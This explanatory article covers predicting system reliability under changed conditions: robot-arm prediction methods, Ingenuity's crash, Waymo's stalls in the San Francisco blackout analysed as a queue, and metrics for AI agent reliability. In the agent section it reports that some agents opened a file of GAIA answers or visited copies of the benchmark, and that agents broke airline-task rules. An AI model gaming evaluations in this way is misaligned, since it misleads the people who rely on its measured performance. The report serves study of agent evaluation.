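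Such failures are to be expected from any method of this kind. Suppose two towns produce identical camera images of flat, shiny road surfaces. In one town the surface is nearly always wet asphalt, and in the other it is usually half a metre of water. A method that uses only the images must predict the same accuracy for both towns, so it will be wrong about at least one. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) expresses the general point using a quantity, λ, that measures how well a single classifier can fit both the old and new labels. Guarantees about the new conditions require some constraint on λ, but engineers generally can't estimate it without new labels.

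It is therefore worth labelling a few hundred images from the new city even when a label-free prediction looks good. With 400 labelled images and an accuracy near 88%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and the result doesn't depend on any line or threshold. The images have to be a random sample of what the taxi will see.

Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't predict whether the taxi will complete its trips, because some errors matter far more than others. The software can misread a hundred parked bicycles without affecting the trip, but the car can be lost if it misreads one flooded underpass.

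### Altered images and a robot arm

Robot researchers have tried to predict success at the whole task. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could identify the conditions that would make a robot arm fail without setting up those conditions. The arm had to grasp objects on a table. Its policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink background.

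Their system, RoboART, starts with photographs from the robot's cameras in normal conditions. An image-editing model changes one thing in each photograph, following a written instruction such as "add a person close to the table". A second model compares four edited versions with the original and keeps the best, or none if all are poor. RoboART then measures how far each edited image is from the normal ones in the policy network's internal representation, where images that the policy treats alike are close together. Images beyond a certain distance count as anomalies. The researchers set that distance so that the share of normal images counted as anomalies matches the policy's failure rate in normal conditions, about 35%. The predicted success rate in a changed condition is the share of edited images that are not anomalies.

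Over 500 physical trials tested RoboART's predictions for two policies in twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 trials for each policy in each condition. The conditions included coloured lights, coloured backgrounds, clutter, a person standing nearby and a table at a different height. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would reduce success more, although intuition might suggest the opposite.

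For one policy, the average difference between predicted and real success rates was 10 percentage points, and the rank correlation between the predicted and real order of the conditions was 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). For the other policy, the figures were 19 points and 0.7. Majumdar and colleagues say that noise would produce an error of roughly 19 points with about 20 trials per condition. That seems too high, because even if every prediction were right on average, chance in the 20 trials and the 100 edited images would produce an average error of only about 10 points. Chance alone may therefore explain the first policy's error, but some of the second policy's error probably comes from the predictions themselves.

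The prediction errors may come more from the assumption that an unfamiliar image means a failed grasp than from the edited pictures. When the researchers applied the same anomaly measure to real photographs of the changed conditions, the errors were 20 and 21 points, though they had only about 20 photographs for each condition. The edits do have flaws. For example, they changed the colour of the light but not the shadows. RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything the cameras don't show, such as an object that is heavier than it looks.

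The rankings were good enough to direct training. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, and success rates there rose two- to sevenfold. Success rates also rose under other light and background colours without new demonstrations. An engineer deciding where to collect data needs only the ranking, so an error of 19 points in the predicted success rate matters less here than it would in a safety claim.

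### Simulators learned from video

RoboART evaluates an episode from its first image, so it can't account for what happens once the arm starts to move. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated the whole episode. They further trained Veo 2, a video-generation model, on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, the adapted model generates the images that four cameras would show. The policy computes its next movements from those images, and the loop repeats. Unlike an ordinary simulator, this one doesn't require engineers to specify the physics of cloth or plastic bags.

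The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

To create new conditions, the researchers edited the opening image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the test covered very few kinds of change.

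They also scored the ranking. For each condition, they took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition the simulator had put in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. The score was 0.06, so the ranking mistakes were small. A simulator that reversed two conditions with real success rates of 60% and 54% would get the same score. When they compared five policies instead of conditions, the predictions worked best for changes of background and added toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart.

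The predicted rates were too low in the new conditions as well. Engineers could try to correct them with physical trials, but the right correction isn't obvious. Suppose the simulator predicts 45% in familiar conditions, where the real rate is 60%, and 30% in a new condition. Adding the missing 15 points gives 45%, while multiplying by 60/45 gives 40%. Engineers can't tell which is right from trials in familiar conditions. Choromanski and colleagues cite other learned simulators that gave some indication of real success rates, but on tasks similar to those the policies had trained on.

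The generated videos also showed how the policies failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. When told "Quick, grab the red block!" in a scene with a person's hand near the block, it touched the hand with its gripper. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both dangerous cases with props, and the real robot behaved as the simulator had predicted. The simulator can therefore find real dangers, but these examples don't show how many it misses.

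Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate. Each episode also lasted only eight seconds, while a robot that drops a cup, looks for it and picks it up again may need a minute. These results are therefore evidence about robustness to changed scenery but provide almost no evidence about recovery.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity landed on Mars with the Perseverance rover in 2021. NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. Before a flight, engineers couldn't rehearse in the next landing area, and the helicopter's long record of success came from easier ground.

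The Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its speed by tracking rocks and other features in images from a downward-looking camera. JPL, which built the helicopter, says in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that the navigation software was designed for flat, pebbly ground. That design suited the planned flights and most of the later ones, but the helicopter then reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples. On Flight 70, in December 2023, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had ever flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024).

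The team's leader, Travis Brown, told a conference that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, according to SpaceNews. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing. The helicopter came down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers allowed for, but seemed undamaged. Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short hop to help the team get its bearings. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. Ingenuity landed with a high sideways speed on what was probably the steepest slope of all its flights, according to its first pilot, Håvard Grip, in the CBS News article *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*. It rotated quickly to align with the ground, and the strain snapped the blades.

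JPL calls this the most likely of several possible scenarios. Grip also said that fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 could have weakened the blades, which may then have broken just before touchdown. The navigation failure is better established, because the flight data show it directly. The camera was not at fault, and the sensors, battery and electronics still worked after the crash.

Before Flight 72, all 71 flights had left Ingenuity able to fly again. The formula for failure-free records would have given the next flight a 71/72 chance of doing the same, or nearly 99%. But most of those flights were over ground with plenty of rocks, so they provided almost no evidence about flying over smooth sand. The number of features the software could track was a better predictor. Engineers can measure it on every successful flight and compare it with the number the software needs for a safe landing.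 The trouble with tracking appeared two flights before the crash. By then the helicopter was already among the ripples and could leave only by flying, so the trouble didn't mean the team should have kept it on the ground.

### Deciding whether a trial is needed

Engineers can use the following procedure to decide whether a prediction is good enough or they need a trial on site.

1. They list the conditions in the new place with their expected shares, and reweight the record. For conditions missing from the record, they calculate the result with no successes and again with nothing but successes. If both results meet the requirement, or both miss it, the average is settled.
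2. If failure in one condition could kill someone or destroy the system, they set a separate requirement for that condition. Otherwise, good results on ordinary trips could hide a deadly one.
3. They write down what the prediction assumes, such as enough visible features on the ground, and measure it in the new place. If the assumption fails, or if the important change is one that their images or simulator can't represent, they run a trial.
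4. They test the prediction method on conditions they already know. For example, they can predict success in snow using only data from dry weather and rain, then compare the prediction with the real 70%. The largest error over several such tests is a rough allowance for the new condition, provided it is no stranger than the ones they hid.
5. If the prediction meets the requirement even after they subtract that allowance, they can rely on it where failures are cheap and reversible. Where failures are dangerous, they still run a trial, starting with the mildest form of the condition and with a person ready to take over.

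For the taxi in freezing fog, suppose the company has tested enough in snow to treat the 92.4% as reliable, and that a foggy trip can fail only by stopping safely. A simulator predicts 85% success in fog, and its largest error on known conditions was 20 points. If the company requires 90% success overall, the taxi has to complete 44% of foggy trips. The prediction is enough to show that it will, because even 20 points lower, at 65%, it is well above 44%. If the company requires 92%, the taxi has to complete about 84% of foggy trips. The prediction is too uncertain to show that it will, but 18 independent foggy trips without a failure would show it at 95% confidence.

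## Checking what happens when many units need help at once

A driverless taxi that can't determine how to proceed at a dark traffic signal can request help from a control room, where a person normally answers within seconds. If a blackout causes hundreds of taxis to request help at once, the answers come late and the taxis wait in the road. Each taxi is working as designed, unlike the units in a common-cause failure, but together they overload the staff they share, so tests of a single taxi can't reveal the problem.

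### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the afternoon of Saturday, December 20, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, which Fortune (2025) reported was nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic signals went dark on many main roads.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. The helpers don't steer. According to a Waymo description quoted by Gizmodo, they can point out closed lanes, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

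Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area. They met the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still out.

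Waymo didn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first dark signals. The sun set at about that time and traffic had been building up, so the cars may have reached more junctions that their software couldn't interpret with confidence, but this is a guess.

California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

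Stalled Waymos also hindered the city's emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stalled Waymo blocked its way. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move another Waymo before more units could get in. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine.

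The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

### More than 7,000 signals crossed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the delays to "a concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog.

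Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail. He argued that when a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, said that remote helpers are there for when a car doesn't respond as it should. She wants federal rules to require backup helpers for a catastrophic failure. Both think companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

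Waymo's figure and the criticism can both be right. More than 7,000 crossings, or about eight for each car, are good evidence that a Waymo can cross a junction with a dark signal, but poor evidence about the fleet as a whole. Waymo didn't publish how long the cars waited, so the count may include cars that blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing. It also can't show how close the helpers came to their limit before 5 pm, or how far they exceeded it afterwards.

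### Saturation

Woods calls this limit saturation, the point at which current demands leave no capacity for the next one. He defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with the capacity that current and upcoming demands will need. He says saturation tends to lead to decompensation, in which disturbances cascade and the organisation's responses become too slow to keep up.

We can measure the load on helpers by modeling the requests as a queue. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 70 helpers, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. (These numbers are for illustration. The fleet is about the size of the one in the blackout, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of helpers to cars, according to SFCTA.) Together, the helpers can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car requests help once every 30 minutes on an ordinary day, about 27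 requests arrive each minute, and the helpers are busy 19% of the time.

Suppose that in a blackout each car needs help again 2 minutes after its last answer. If a helper were always free, each car would send a request every 2.5 minutes and the fleet would send 320 a minute, more than twice what the helpers can handle. A queue forms, but it levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. It stops growing when cars join it only as fast as the helpers release them, at 140 a minute.

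To find the wait, let N be the number of cars, X the number of answers per minute, Z the minutes a car drives between an answer and its next request, and R the minutes it stands still for each request, including the 30 seconds of service. Each car gets one answer every Z + R minutes, so X = N/(Z + R). Rearranging gives

R = N/X − Z = 800/140 − 2 ≈ 3.7 minutes

At any moment, about 520 of the 800 cars are standing still (XR = 140 × 3.7), with 70 getting help and 450 in the queue. No single car or helper has become worse. The cars send the questions their designers intended, and the helpers answer as quickly as before.

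The same calculation for other intervals shows how suddenly the trouble starts:

| Minutes of driving between requests | Helpers' time in use | Minutes stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% | 0.5 | 13 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.5 | 38 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.5 | 62 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.7 | 240 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.7 | 520 |

When the interval is longer than about 5.2 minutes, cars get their answers almost as fast as on a quiet day. Once it falls below that limit, shortening the interval by another minute adds 140 stopped cars. These figures are averages that ignore chance fluctuations, which would add a little waiting when the interval is just above the limit.

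A company that monitors only waiting times will therefore notice an overload late. When cars ask for help every 6 minutes, waiting times look normal, but the helpers are free only 12% of the time. The share of time they are busy rises well before waiting times do, which is a good reason to monitor the risk of saturation, as Woods proposes.

Fleet size matters as much as the interval. With 2 minutes between requests, 70 helpers can serve 350 cars without a queue. On an ordinary day they could serve nearly 4,300. A company that sets its staffing by ordinary days could therefore let its fleet grow to twelve times what its helpers can manage in a blackout, and see no sign of trouble until one came. Small outages might not reveal the problem either. If only 250 of the 800 cars were in the dark area, the whole fleet would send about 118 requests a minute, still within the limit. Waymo says that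 its confirmation checks date from its early deployment and worked well in smaller outages, as one would expect from a queue like this.

The real backlog was much milder than the one in the example. The example's 800 cars would make 8,400 stops in an hour, nearly all longer than two minutes, while Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops that long in eleven hours. But the example assumes that helpers work as fast in a crisis as on a quiet day. If jammed junctions are harder to judge and each request takes 45 seconds, the helpers can answer only 93 requests a minute, stops lengthen from 3.7 minutes to 6.6, and more than 600 cars are stopped at once.

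### What Waymo changed

Waymo's remedies change different terms of the formula. Its operations staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they make fewer requests at dark signals and Z lengthens. The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests so that it can act sooner, for instance by taking cars off the road, which reduces N. Cummings's backup helpers would raise X.

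Lengthening Z is probably the cheapest of these, since going from 2 minutes to 6 would remove the queue in the example without adding helpers. But Waymo introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution", and removing them is safe only if the helpers rarely changed what the car was about to do. Waymo gave no figure for how often they did in either of its accounts.

### What California's regulators concluded

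The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Both said in December that they were looking into the blackout, but neither appears to have published a conclusion about it.

When the Commission questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026, a representative admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its filing three weeks later, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's new rules to address. San Francisco disagreed, and SFMTA asked the state to make companies have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and test those plans in joint exercises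 with the city.

In May the Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff letter of 14 August, found the answer "responsive" and let Waymo expand into more of the state. "Responsive" means only that Waymo had answered the question, not that its procedures would work in another blackout. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting to the expansion, but the staff replied that whether the cars could operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV.

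Three weeks later a commissioner proposed the first new rules. The headings in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) cover permit exemptions, airports and other administrative matters, but none covers blackouts or emergency plans. The DMV ordered Waymo's cars off California's freeways in November, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones.

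### The holiday gridlock of July 2026

Seven months after the blackout, Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again, for a different reason. More than 100,000 people came to the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026. After the fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars.

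Waymo blamed the congestion, with some justification, since the city's transit agency apologised for its failures that night. But a driverless car with a flat battery makes a jam worse because it blocks its lane. Other cars then wait longer and use more of their own charge, and tow trucks have to come through the same traffic.

Range in kilometres is a poor guide to this danger because a car uses power even when it isn't moving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stationary car uses 4 kilowatts to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning. With 10 kilowatt-hours left, it could drive about 40 km, more than enough to get back to a depot, but it could stand in a jam for only two and a half hours. If 60 trapped cars have charges spread evenly between 5 and 65 kilowatt-hours, a three-hour jam uses 12 kilowatt-hours per car and stops about 7 of them. If those 7 extend the jam to five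 hours, about 15 cars run flat in total.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Lurie to the state's transportation secretary, which cites reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". Lurie asked for overrides that work and for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was going over the lessons with officials. The gridlock is weak evidence of whether the December fixes work, since nothing suggests the traffic signals were dark that night.

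### Finding the limit before an emergency does

Engineers can look for this kind of failure before it happens. The first job is to list everything the units share, and next to each item the event that would make most of them need it at once. For a taxi fleet, the list might begin like this:

| Shared resource | Event that makes all the cars need it | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote helpers | Blackout or flood | Number of helpers and time per request |
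| Hotline for first responders | Any event that stalls many cars | Number of staff and length of a call |
| Depots and chargers | Recall of the whole fleet | Parking bays, chargers and backup power |
| Mobile network | Earthquake or large crowd | Connections each mast can carry |
| Recovery crews | Mass stall in heavy traffic | Number of crews and time per car |

The worst events raise demand for a resource and reduce its supply at the same time. On the day of the blackout, Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 pm, two hours before its helpers fell behind, because some of its own facilities had lost power. An earthquake could damage roads, signals and the mobile network together, so the engineers should check each event against the whole list instead of stopping at the first match.

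The next job is to calculate the limit of each resource. For helpers, it is the number of cars they can serve without a queue:

N_max = helpers × (Z + S) / S

where S is the time a helper spends on a request. This is where the figure of 350 cars came from. Recovery crews are simpler. If ten crews take half an hour for each car, 63 stranded cars take more than three hours. The same arithmetic applies outside traffic. Suppose a storm forces six underwater vehicles to surface, their support ship needs 40 minutes to lift each one out, and their batteries can hold them in place for three hours. The ship will save four of them. Engineers have to repeat these sums whenever the fleet grows, because the limit on an unchanged staff stays where it was.

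Z and S are the least certain numbers in such a calculation because both come from ordinary days. The company can measure them in a rehearsal, without blocking any streets, by replaying the requests from a real outage to its helpers and raising the rate in steps until waits begin. If waits begin at 100 requests a minute instead of the calculated 140, the helpers are slower under pressure than the company assumed. San Francisco asked for tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency, and for exercises on the road. A tabletop exercise can settle who calls whom, but participants have to call the hotline to find out whether anyone answers.

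Finally, the engineers have to test what happens once requests for help exceed the limit, and check that the fallback doesn't depend on whatever has run out. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its hotline, so the surge that stalled the cars also held up the people trying to report them. Sending the cars back to the depot has a similar weakness, because they still have to cross dark signals on the way and may ask for help at each one. The incidents that the city recorded that day peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Parking at the nearest safe kerb puts less load on the helpers than returning to the depot.

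A direct test is to simulate the whole fleet, cut off every helper at once, and measure how many cars block a lane and for how long. The manual override needs a separate trial with a real firefighter and a car that has a flat battery.

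## Measuring AI agents that work through software

Unlike a vehicle on a road or seabed, a software agent that rebooks forty travellers after a cancelled flight works through websites, files and programs. Most of these belong to other companies, which can change them without notice.

### What surrounds a software agent

An AI agent that works through software usually has two parts. A language model decides what to do next, and a program called a scaffold passes the model's decisions to tools, such as a web browser or a flight database, and returns the results. Everything else, including the person who gives the instructions, belongs to the operating environment.

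The payment service may stop responding for an hour. The booking site may rename a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", or the database may start listing the arrival time before the departure time. A customer may type "pls cancel my flight thx" instead of a full sentence.

An outage usually produces an error message, so the agent has a chance to notice it, but reordered data may not produce one. If an agent always reads the first time in a list as the departure, reordering the list will make it book people onto the wrong flights, and every step will seem to have worked. Similarly, jamming a vehicle's satellite positioning is easier to detect than spoofing it.

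The right response to a failure also depends on when it happens. If the payment service fails before it charges a card, the agent should try again. If it fails just after, trying again charges the traveller twice. The error message may be the same in both cases.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

The broadest attempt to measure these things comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

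| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
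| | Environment | The same, with changed interfaces and data formats |
| | Prompt | The same, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
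| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

They use "reliability" for the whole set of dimensions, which is much wider than the probability R(t). The classical definition requires a clear idea of failure, an operational profile and stated conditions, and they argue that agents so far have none of the three. Their overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

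The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles an airline's customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database of bookings. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

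Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with tool failures, with renamed fields and new date formats, and with five rewordings of each instruction that included typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the language model GPT-4o checked the logs for broken rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains two problems in the preprint that the final version of the study corrects. First, the formula for outcome consistency scored every task as 0 unless all five runs agreed. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a task with four successes in five now scores 0.36. Second, agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the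 file and blocked the common copies.

### Results by dimension

Across the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker in late November 2026, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that two years of fast progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. How small the gains look depends partly on the scale. The worst agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect score and the best 0.13, less than half as much. Several component scores were also near 1 from the start, so they had little room to rise.

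Consistency is the weakest point. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and agents that can solve a task often fail it on another run. They choose similar kinds of action from run to run (0.77 to 0.90) but vary the order more (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score can be a bad sign. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, higher than most agents that solve at least half the tasks.

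Most agents score close to 1 on robustness to tool failures and changed formats, but scores for reworded instructions are lower, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, while several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. They suggest that a small misreading does little damage to an airline agent because it has few valid moves, but can start an entirely different search on the open web.

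Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Discrimination matters more than calibration to a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to find the 20% it got wrong.

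Recent models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation on τ-bench.

### A ratio that can favour the worse agent

The formula for fault robustness is

R_fault = min(accuracy under faults / normal accuracy, 1)

This ratio compares an agent with its own normal level, so the worse performer can score higher, as with the two taxi fleets in a storm. An agent that completes 90% of tasks normally and 72% when tools fail scores 0.8. One that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, even though the first agent still completes far more tasks when tools fail.

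On the tracker, for example, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has a perfect 1.00 for faults, while one with 79.0% accuracy has 0.95, even though the second still solves roughly 75% of its tasks when tools fail. The difference between the two scores may also be noise. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so in a single run one extra failure lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points, enough to take an agent with 80% accuracy from 1.00 to 0.95. The cap at 1 adds a smaller problem, because it discards lucky gains under faults but keeps unlucky losses.

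A fairer report gives the agent's accuracy both with and without faults. It also helps to count the tasks that the agent solves normally but fails under faults, and compare that with the number it solves in one normal run but fails in the next, because an inconsistent agent will fail some tasks even without faults.

### How many faults reached the agents

The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they look because the test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. But in their published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2.1% of calls reach the agent as failures.

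For a task with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing any failure, compared with 89% without the automatic retries. Most runs in the fault test were therefore ordinary runs with a few short delays.

Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, refusals for too many requests and broken connections made up 90% of them. Incomplete and empty results, which an agent might mistake for real data, made up 7%. Once retries are taken into account, these results affected about one call in 700. A score of 1.00 on this test is therefore almost no evidence that an agent would notice if it received only half a list of flights.

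### Testing for a constant failure rate

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so it is useful to know how success declines with length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known source of data. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a curve of success against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured by the time a person needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

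Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is the constant failure rate from reliability engineering, with R(t) = exp(−λt), and it fixes the ratio between the two horizons:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322

Three equal stretches of work in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 51% chance of all succeeding, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given the noise.

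The fit is worse for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so if its failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be at least 5.2 hours. The measured 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 times the 50% horizon.

Part of this gap could be measurement error. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its August page listed no later model. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

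Errors in the human times also widen the gap between the two horizons. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out no change or a change twice as large. Applying those corrections to 16 hours and 3.1 hours gives 11.2 and 3.7 hours, a ratio of 0.33. This is almost exactly the ratio expected under a constant rate, but the match is weak evidence for one because the corrections are so uncertain and the 16 hours is only a lower limit.

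### Tasks that differ in difficulty

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, so that its chance of success halves with every hour of human work, and the other half are easy, so that its chance halves only every 20 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, but average success across all the tasks falls to 80% at about 41 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The average falls quickly at first as the agent fails more of the hard tasks, then more slowly because most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

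Repeated runs show that an agent's chance of success differs between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

Users can stop giving an agent the tasks it always fails once they know which ones those are, but if it can fail at random on any task, they need to check its work every time.

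By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from Shenzhen, shows that the curves can't support this. METR's fitted curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting S to 0.8 gives T₈₀/T₅₀ = 4^(−1/β), so the ratio is a quarter or less whenever β is 1 or less. Zhao proves that every such curve could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. With β below 1, it could equally come from tasks whose failure rates fall or rise as the work goes on.

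Repeated runs can help tell these apart. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is exp(−λt)², or exp(−λ × 2t), which is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. This is true for any λ, so it also holds for the average over many tasks, provided long and short tasks have the same mix of failure rates. The length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It will be less than half if failure rates fall within a task, and more than half if they rise.

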